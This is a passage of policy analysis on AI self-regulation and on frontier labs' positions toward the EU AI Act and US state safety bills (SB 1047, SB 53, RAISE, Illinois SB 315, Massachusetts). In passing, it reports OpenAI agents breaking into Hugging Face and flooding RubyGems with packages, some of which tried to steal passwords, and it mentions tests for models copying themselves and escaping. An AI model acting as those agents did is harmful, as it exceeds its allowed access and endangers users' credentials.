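| Penalties | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, closure by the regulator | Expulsion, never used |

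King and Lenox drew several of these comparisons from Rees's work. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because it could punish a utility that ignored INPO. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders, such as a government agency or independent auditors.

The differences all favored INPO, so two cases cannot show which of them mattered most. Competition probably explains a good deal. Utilities were less able than the two AI labs in the earlier example to win customers by skimping on safety, which made INPO's job easier. A chemical company that spent heavily on pollution control, by contrast, could lose sales to one that did not.

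Industries have also done badly when they policed themselves without a regulator behind them. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities persuaded the EPA to leave coal ash to a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

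### A FINRA for AI

The most discussed proposal for AI copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities brokers, who fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules and can change them. Lawyers call this a supervised self-regulatory organisation. A broker has to belong to FINRA to trade, so expulsion puts it out of business.

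In April, Thomas (2026) proposed in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Congress create a similar body for frontier labs. He argued that compulsory membership would stop labs from losing customers to rivals that spend less time on safety. In his example, a lab whose model scores above a set level on a test for biological risk must run further tests before release. If it releases the model without them, the body can suspend the model and fine the lab, and a federal agency can sue if the body does nothing.

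In July, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) filled in the details. Membership would cover any company with a model that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. The supervising agency could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the industry's version was inadequate. This would give the agency much the same role the NRC has behind INPO. A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay for the body, so no lab could threaten to withhold its contribution.

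By then the idea had powerful supporters, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a version under the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) said it was unclear what tests the administration would require or who would pay for them.

### Objections to the FINRA model

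The body could become a cartel, since it might have only a dozen members, each with enormous political influence. FINRA's predecessor had this kind of trouble in 1994, when researchers noticed that dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC then required more outsiders on the governing board. Thomas thinks the danger is smaller in AI because training a frontier model already costs billions, so the cost of complying would hardly keep anyone out. That argument does not address the risk Callander described, that the first companies to reach the market will write standards around their own technical approach. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* supports such a body but recommends that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless it proves its worth.

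The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects on constitutional grounds. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot let a private group make binding rules without government approval. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to FINRA's power to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its procedure, and in April 2026 a district court rejected a broader challenge. So an AI body could probably survive a court challenge, but only if a government agency had real power over it.

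A supervisor of AI labs could also use that power to favour the president's friends. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the president, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). To prevent this, Thomas relies on the body's own board, which the president could not dismiss. But under his plan the supervisor would have to approve every rule, so a hostile president could still block the rules.

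Gadinis prefers the model of accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and outside auditors check that companies follow them. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973, which remained a club for a quarter of a century. By his own account, it became independent of the industry in 2001 because the SEC, the US securities regulator, refused to recognise its rules otherwise.

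INPO is also hard to copy. The oil spill commission warned that nuclear plants stand on fixed sites and use a few known designs, while oil companies work in changing conditions and may not want rivals to see their technology. AI labs resemble the oil companies, and they compete for customers more directly than utilities do. Insurers could also put less pressure on them. Thomas points out that the private nuclear pool offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, because insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. The labs have not had an equivalent of Three Mile Island either, since the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents did not stop the industry from growing.

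### A standards body without a regulator

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they were now going ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

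The body would have only three founders, few enough for each company to watch the others closely, as the utilities do. But no law would make a competitor join, and no regulator would be prepared to punish a member that ignored the body. Responsible Care had the same gaps in the 1990s. The labs could narrow these gaps by letting outsiders inspect their work and publish the results, which the chemical companies did not do.

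At the end of September the White House chose to stay with self-regulation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, published after the companies met President Trump, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. A morally binding commitment is weaker than INPO's hold over its members, who could lose their insurance.

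## AI labs on licensing, the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, the head of OpenAI asked Congress to create a regulator that could shut his company down. Over the next three years, lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento wrote rules for AI, and most of the large developers liked those rules much less than they had liked the idea of regulation. The White House commitments of September 2026 did not place the frontier labs under a regulator.

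### Altman's request for a licence

Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. The transcript is in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a developer that ignored its safety standards. Models would have to pass tests before release, for example to show that they could not copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would check the results. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that the agency should be able to put a company out of business, and Altman agreed.

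Altman also said the easiest way to decide who would need a licence was by how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but he preferred to look at what the model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He did not want to slow down start-ups, open-source projects or individual researchers. He said the licence was for much more powerful future systems, not existing models, so it might have put little burden on OpenAI at first.

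IBM disagreed. Montgomery saw no need for a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

Bruce Yandle applied his "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to the hearing in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He accepted that Altman might be sincere but thought that licensing could give OpenAI a first-mover advantage, because the company would help set the standards for everyone else. He noted that Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared an AI licence to a driving licence. Yandle also worried that regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products together with officials, could let competitors learn what the others were developing and so give them less reason to compete.

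The exemption for small developers counts against the simplest version of this argument, since a company that wanted to keep out newcomers would want the licence to apply to them. But a newcomer threatens OpenAI only when its models approach the frontier, and at that point it would need a licence under standards that the first companies had helped to write. Altman told the senators that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but the company still had investors and interests of its own. The larger problem with using the testimony as evidence is that Altman described the agency only in outline, so he could support it without accepting any particular terms.

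### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

The European Union was already drafting the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and puts strict duties, such as human oversight, on those it classes as "high risk". Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to obtain records of what OpenAI had asked for. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high risk. That September the company sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high risk "by itself", although customers could use it in high-risk ways.

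OpenAI made its main requests eight months before the Senate hearing, but it kept lobbying into 2023. In March it demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to officials. In May, the month he testified, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU AI Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a version of the AI Act that gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. Earlier drafts had suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high risk, but the new text put them in a separate category, "foundation models", with fewer duties. It required developers to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Parliament also left out an amendment that OpenAI had opposed, which would have classed a system as high risk if its output could pass for human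 work. OpenAI had argued that drafting job descriptions or exam questions should not count as high risk, and lawmakers added an exemption for systems that only help people make decisions.

OpenAI may not be solely responsible, since Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to high-risk tasks rather than on those that build general-purpose models. In Laufer and colleagues' model, developers have a selfish reason to welcome that arrangement.

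Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when they proposed making those measures the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had commented on the draft at policymakers' request and still supported the Act's goals. A better defence is that Altman's position in Washington was compatible with the company's in Brussels. He wanted strict rules for dangerous future models, and a model that drafts exam questions for a teacher to check is not dangerous just because it is large. But OpenAI does not seem to have pressed for such rules in Brussels. A Commission source said of the 2022 meeting that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

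The final Act, which followed the Parliament's version, puts extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, these developers must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label for its models, but the Act still regulates them.

### What SB 1047 required

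In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed the first American law aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and more than $100 million of computing power. It also covered new versions made by fine-tuning (further training) such a model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, at a cost of over $10 million.

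SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The definition covered other harms of similar severity, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

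Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down fully and promptly. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published its model would not have had to disable copies on other people's computers. The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security plan, and publish it with any necessary redactions. The plan had to specify how the company would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down.

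SB 1047 would have required developers to test a model before release and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and have a senior executive sign a yearly statement of compliance.

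The attorney general could sue developers who broke the law. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $150 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $15 million and $45 million. Courts could also award damages, which had no fixed limit. A court would judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care by considering the quality of its safety plan, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of similar developers.

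SB 1047 was in some ways milder than what Altman had proposed to the Senate. It included tests, outside audits and a computing threshold that exempted small developers, but it did not require companies to get a licence.

### Anthropic's amendments

Lawmakers changed SB 1047 repeatedly before the final vote. An early version also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. Legislators removed that clause by the summer of 2024 under political pressure, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*. At least one change made the bill stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed outside audits from 2028, but the final bill required them from 2026.

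Anthropic gave the most detailed response of any lab. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support SB 1047 but would if legislators made all of its amendments, and "may or may not" if they made only some. Its main objection was that the state could punish a company for an inadequate safety plan before anyone had been harmed. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked best, so regulators might enforce the wrong ones. Its own safety policy was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product.

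Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Each company would write and publish its own plan and be truthful about it. If defects in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, because it could not have prevented the attack. An AI developer, however, can train its model to refuse.

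The threat of a lawsuit deters a company less as the possible catastrophe gets larger, because the company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Anthropic's proposal relied on deterrence, so it would have worked best for harms that a developer could pay for without going bankrupt.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some functions moved to an existing agency |
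| Penalise companies before any harm only for missing or false plans, or imminent danger | Main penalties limited to harm or imminent danger, but earlier court orders still possible |
| Consider the quality of the safety plan when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Adopted |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Checks kept |
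| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours kept |
| Protect only direct employees who blow the whistle | Contractors' staff still protected |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Category kept |

Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists another important change in August, which required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

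On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that SB 1047 was about halfway between the original bill and what it had asked for. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It particularly liked that companies would have to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, since some developers had no plan and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public. Anthropic still worried that the state might use the audits or court orders to dictate safety methods. It would have preferred a federal law, but it expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

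A wish to raise rivals' costs could explain some of this. Anthropic had published its safety policy before Wiener proposed the bill, so it would have had less to change than a competitor without one. The reasonable care test also favoured a company whose plan compared well with its rivals'. But most of Anthropic's amendments would have made the law cheaper for every developer, which fits that motive poorly. Two of them, on pricing and customer checks, would mainly have helped cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which had invested in Anthropic.

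Accommodation is a better explanation, at least for the July letter, in which Anthropic offered its support in exchange for milder terms. It fits the August letter less well, because by then Anthropic had most of the concessions it was likely to get and could have stayed silent or asked for a veto, as companies that wanted no law did. Its lukewarm endorsement still helped Wiener because the other large labs were opposing his bill.

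### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. He wrote that separate state laws would create competition for scarce experts, and that SB 1047 might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

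OpenAI had some grounds for preferring federal regulation. Altman had asked for a federal agency, and California's attorney general does not have the federal government's knowledge of weapons. But Wiener also preferred a federal law. According to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*, he said that he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted, but that Congress was paralysed. OpenAI's letter supported three bills in Congress, which it described as backing the federal AI Safety Institute, widening access to AI technology and funding AI education. None of them would have required OpenAI to test its models or submit to an audit.

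In appealing to Washington, Kwon was therefore asking Wiener to give up a bill with real duties in return for a federal law that did not exist. OpenAI could have offered to support SB 1047 until Congress replaced it, since the bill already deferred to any conflicting federal law. It did not, which suggests that it preferred no binding rule to this one, whatever it thought of licensing in principle.

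Meta had the clearest commercial reason to object. It gave away its Llama models for anyone to modify, so it had little control over what users did with them. In a letter reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, a Meta executive complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of having to meet standards that did not yet exist. Government Technology reported that the company also feared being responsible for other people's misuse. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, answered that a company that imposes a severe risk on the public without good reason should accept the consequences.

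The August amendments only partly addressed Meta's concern. Someone who spent enough on fine-tuning a copy would become its developer and take on the legal duties. But copies modified with less computing power would still count as derivatives of Meta's model, and Meta would have to take reasonable care to keep them from causing a catastrophe.

Google also raised concerns in a letter to Wiener, according to ThePrint. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters.

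Elon Musk took the other side, writing on X on 26 August that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. He said he had argued for AI regulation for more than twenty years, which is some evidence that he believed in it. He also had a reason to want his competitors to slow down, since his company, xAI, had started later and he was suing OpenAI. But xAI would have had to obey the same rules once its models crossed the threshold.

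### Whether the bill protected large companies

Opponents warned that SB 1047 would leave AI to a few rich companies, according to Fortune (2024). Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told Bloomberg Law that the bill "might protect the Big Tech" (*AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*). The institute gets some of its funding from Google and IBM.

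The argument that SB 1047 directly protected rich companies is weak. A start-up that spent less than $100 million on a model had no duties under the bill's main provisions, and most of those rich companies tried to stop the bill. Wiener's draft also barred members of its new oversight board from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

The indirect version of the argument is better. Many start-ups and universities build on models that others release for free. If Meta had stopped releasing Llama to avoid liability, those that relied on it would have had to pay a company such as OpenAI for access, although the bill would not have applied to them. OpenAI and Google might have gained customers, but both opposed the bill. Either they thought the benefit was too small to justify the cost, or they expected Meta to keep releasing its models.

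### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the Senate gave final approval on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it regulated large models even when people used them for basic tasks, but ignored smaller, specialised ones that could become "equally or even more dangerous".

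The second objection arose partly from the industry's success in changing the bill. Earlier in 2024, legislators had dropped a clause that would have covered some smaller models if they performed as well as large ones. The thresholds would also have become looser over time. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the cost of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. A developer could then do more than 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations before reaching $100 million. The bill let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027, but did not let it lower the dollar amount.

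Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only law might be justified if Congress failed to act, provided it rested on evidence about what AI systems could do. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener.

### The EU Code of Practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the most powerful models. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for these developers are binding and took effect that August.

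| Company | SB 1047 in 2024 | EU Code of Practice in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Raised concerns | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused |
| xAI | Musk in favour | Signed the safety chapter only |

Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI accepted the rules on safety, as Musk had in California, but not the rest, calling the copyright provisions an overreach.

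OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 but signed the Code, mainly because defeating the bill would spare them such a law in California, while refusing the Code would not exempt them from the AI Act. Labs that refused would still have to comply with the Act and would need another way to prove it. The Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories followed the Code, and promised them "increased trust". Signing was therefore much less burdensome than the list of commitments suggested, especially for labs that already had their own safety plans.

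Signing the Code of Practice did, however, commit companies to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that their models help to cause. The Act's text may not require this. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Act defines a serious incident in terms of deaths, damage to infrastructure or property, and similar harms, and that "property" probably means physical objects. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act imposes the same duty on companies that did not sign, so Meta may not have avoided it by refusing. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and Meta could challenge them without breaking a commitment.

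Large companies commented on drafts of the Code, and those that signed got a friendlier regulator, but it is hard to call this capture when small European developers could sign on the same terms and several did. Weak enforcement is a more serious worry, because the Commission relies on companies to report their own incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It did not report an incident two months earlier, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. The Institute for Law & AI thinks uncertainty about what the Act requires may be part of the reason.

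## AI labs and state safety laws, 2025 and 2026

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics and industry experts what California should do instead. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency, and state lawmakers have since built on it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate has passed a stricter proposal, which has divided the labs.

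### California's SB 53

SB 53 lets each company write its own safety rules and penalises it for hiding or breaking them. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Before they release a powerful new model, they must also publish a report on its risks.

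Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also give it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Employees who report dangers get legal protection. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Wiener left the most contested parts of SB 1047 out of SB 53, which does not make companies liable for catastrophes their models cause, require them to be able to shut a model down, or place duties on companies that rent out computing power. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 but removed it in late August, shortly before the final votes. Companies must disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use them. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* pointed out that the state would therefore learn of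 a broken promise mainly if an employee spoke up. Audits were back on California's agenda by October 2026, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. Its position had changed little, because the new bill met three of its requests that SB 1047 had not, on reporting deadlines, customer checks and the catch-all category of critical harm. Around the time states were debating these bills, Anthropic also published its own template for legislators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found Anthropic's template to be one of the two mildest of nine proposals and agreements. The template was the only one of the nine without a duty to protect models from theft.

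SB 53 added little to what Anthropic was already doing. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other labs already followed, such as publishing safety policies and detailed reports on new models. But labs can drop voluntary practices, and Anthropic warned that they might cut back their safety programmes to compete. This is the problem of the two AI labs that both skip testing, and SB 53 helps to solve it only if a lab loses more by breaking the rules than it gains. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year by May 2026, or $1 million every eleven minutes. A $1 million fine alone would hardly deter a lab that wanted to release a model a week early.

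The published frameworks may deter labs more than the fines do. If a model caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers could compare what the company had promised with what it did, and courts could use the frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care. But a lab that promises very little has less to fear. In the month that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, one critic called xAI's new framework "dreadful". The bill would require xAI to follow that framework, but not to write a better one.

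Much of the industry still lobbied against SB 53. In 2024 trade groups and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz had complained mainly about liability. Once liability was dropped, opponents complained, mostly in private meetings, about needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation had sponsored SB 1047, said that some of them were "just never going to be happy". They may have had a better reason than he suggested, since a mild law in California could encourage other states to pass stricter ones. Newsom signed SB 53 later that month.

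### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own safety bill. CSIS describes how much the RAISE Act changed before it became final.

The original bill applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and at least $100 million to train. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing power cost at least $5 million. Legislators probably had the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind, since it had released a powerful distilled model that January. The bill also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers.

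Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after strong opposition to the audits. The final text omits the audits and the whistleblower protections, and it replaces the cost thresholds with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

The change of threshold helps start-ups. A company that had raised $2 billion and spent $150 million on its first model would have had to comply with the original bill in full, even with no sales. Under the final Act, it is exempt from the main duties until its revenue passes $500 million. The clause on distilled models could also have burdened companies that make cheap imitations of the leading labs' products. A lab that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have wanted to keep both the original threshold and that clause.

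OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the Act when Hochul signed it, but repeated that they would prefer a federal law. Support that a company gives only once a law is certain is poor evidence that the company wanted it, as Hacker and Pierson warned about employers and pensions. The Act also added little to what SB 53 already required of them. It required them to report incidents sooner and keep the state informed about who owned them, and it set larger fines for repeated violations.

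### Illinois and the liability bill

OpenAI backed Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for the most serious harms their models cause, and Anthropic opposed it. The two companies agreed about another Illinois bill.

OpenAI's position resembles that of Philip Morris, which hoped regulation would protect it from lawsuits. Anthropic's position is harder to explain by narrow self-interest, because it builds the same kind of models and the liability limit would have protected it too. Its opposition was consistent with its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, which relied on liability to deter careless developers. Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. If it trusted its own safety work to make its models less likely than its rivals' to cause a disaster, it could expect the threat of lawsuits to cost those rivals more.

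Illinois's AI safety bill, SB 315, passed the state House unanimously in spring 2026 and became law that summer. It combines California's transparency rules with an annual outside audit of whether a company has followed its own safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The American Innovators Network, which is backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and other trade groups opposed it. Build American AI, whose parent organisation has backing from OpenAI's side and Andreessen Horowitz, declared its support only after the bill had passed, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

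| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million if repeated | $3 million if repeated |

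The Future of Privacy Forum is the source for the deadlines. CSIS gives 15 days for Illinois, and both say California's deadline is 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger.

SB 315 was the first of these laws to go beyond the practices Anthropic had listed when it endorsed SB 53. An auditor can find that a company ignored its own policy even if no employee reports it. But the audit measures the company against rules the company wrote, and the full duties apply only to the largest developers. Transformer took the labs' endorsements as a sign that they did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

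Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigned for all three laws, called SB 315 "the next step in AI safety" and expected states to go further. That is a problem for any company that backed SB 315 as an accommodation, because the bill could not stop another state from asking for more, as the Massachusetts Senate did about two months later.

### Massachusetts and the four-monthly evaluation

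The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) was nearly a copy of SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold, fines of up to $1 million and no compulsory audit. In July 2026 senators put AI safety rules into a much larger economic development bill, and during the debate they added an amendment that made the rules far stricter.

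The amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require large developers to do three new things:

- They would publish a report on the catastrophic risks from their models at least every 180 days, covering any internal model much more capable than the ones they had released.
- They would hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had complied with the law's other safety duties, much as in Illinois.
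- They would hire independent evaluators to assess the dangers of the models themselves at least every 120 days.

The evaluators would get access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents. They would examine each type of catastrophic risk and assess whether the models could automate AI research, which might make other dangers harder to control. They would also note any disagreements with the company's own risk report. They would publish their findings within 30 days, with redactions to protect information such as trade secrets.

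A company would also have to engage evaluators within 30 days of publishing each risk report. If it published reports 180 days apart, the evaluations that followed them would usually be more than 120 days apart, so it would need another one in between, for a total of about four a year. A company that published a report every 120 days could manage with three. Either schedule is much more demanding than an annual audit.

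*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described the Massachusetts proposal as the strictest of any state. The state could not use the findings to stop a company from developing AI. The attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026).

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The safety groups Encode and the Secure AI Project sided with Anthropic.

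Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI said the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect people from the attacks legislators feared. It also wanted states to follow a common standard. Its executives wrote to legislators in August that "fragmented oversight" would be an unhappy result and suggested annual audits like those in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

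The amendment does not make a company wait for an evaluation before it releases a model, which weakens the argument about delay. Evaluations would still take up the time of safety staff, who might otherwise be preparing the next release. The argument for uniform rules is reasonable, since satisfying fifty different sets of evaluators would waste a great deal of work. But it does not favour the Illinois rules over the stricter Massachusetts ones, because the two states would match just as well if Illinois adopted the Massachusetts rules.

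OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when the likely alternative was no state law. It then endorsed SB 315, and within months recommended the Illinois approach to legislators considering something stricter. This looks like accommodation. Hacker and Pierson would say that OpenAI's support for annual audits depended on what else was on the agenda. But OpenAI may also have changed its mind about audits and sincerely think that evaluations every four months are too many. Its own agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had made outside checks harder to oppose.

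Accommodation does not explain Anthropic's support. The House version of the bill had no rules on frontier AI, and Governor Maura Healey had not proposed any. If Anthropic had stayed silent, Massachusetts would most likely have imposed no new duty. Instead, Anthropic supported a rule that would let outsiders examine its unreleased models and publicly dispute its claims about them.

The Massachusetts proposal would add more to Anthropic's existing practice than any of the three enacted state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements that let a federal testing centre evaluate their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in 2026. But these agreements were voluntary, and the proposal would set a fixed testing schedule and require the evaluators to publish a report each time.

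Anthropic would still benefit from a rule that also binds OpenAI and Google. If the labs share a reputation, as nuclear utilities do, Anthropic gains when evaluators catch a competitor's mistake. It may also expect to do better than its rivals in published evaluations. CSIS cites a tracker that graded labs on the safety promises they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, with Anthropic getting a B– and the other leading labs a C or worse. These motives are compatible with a sincere belief that the evaluations are needed, so the company's support for the proposal does not show whether self-interest, belief or both are behind it.

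### Where the Massachusetts bill stands

The House passed its version on 8 July by 148 votes to 2. The Senate passed its own later that month, the House rejected the Senate's changes on 30 July, and each chamber appointed three negotiators, according to PolicyRisk's *Massachusetts H 5576*. The negotiators include Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, and Representative Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House budget committee.

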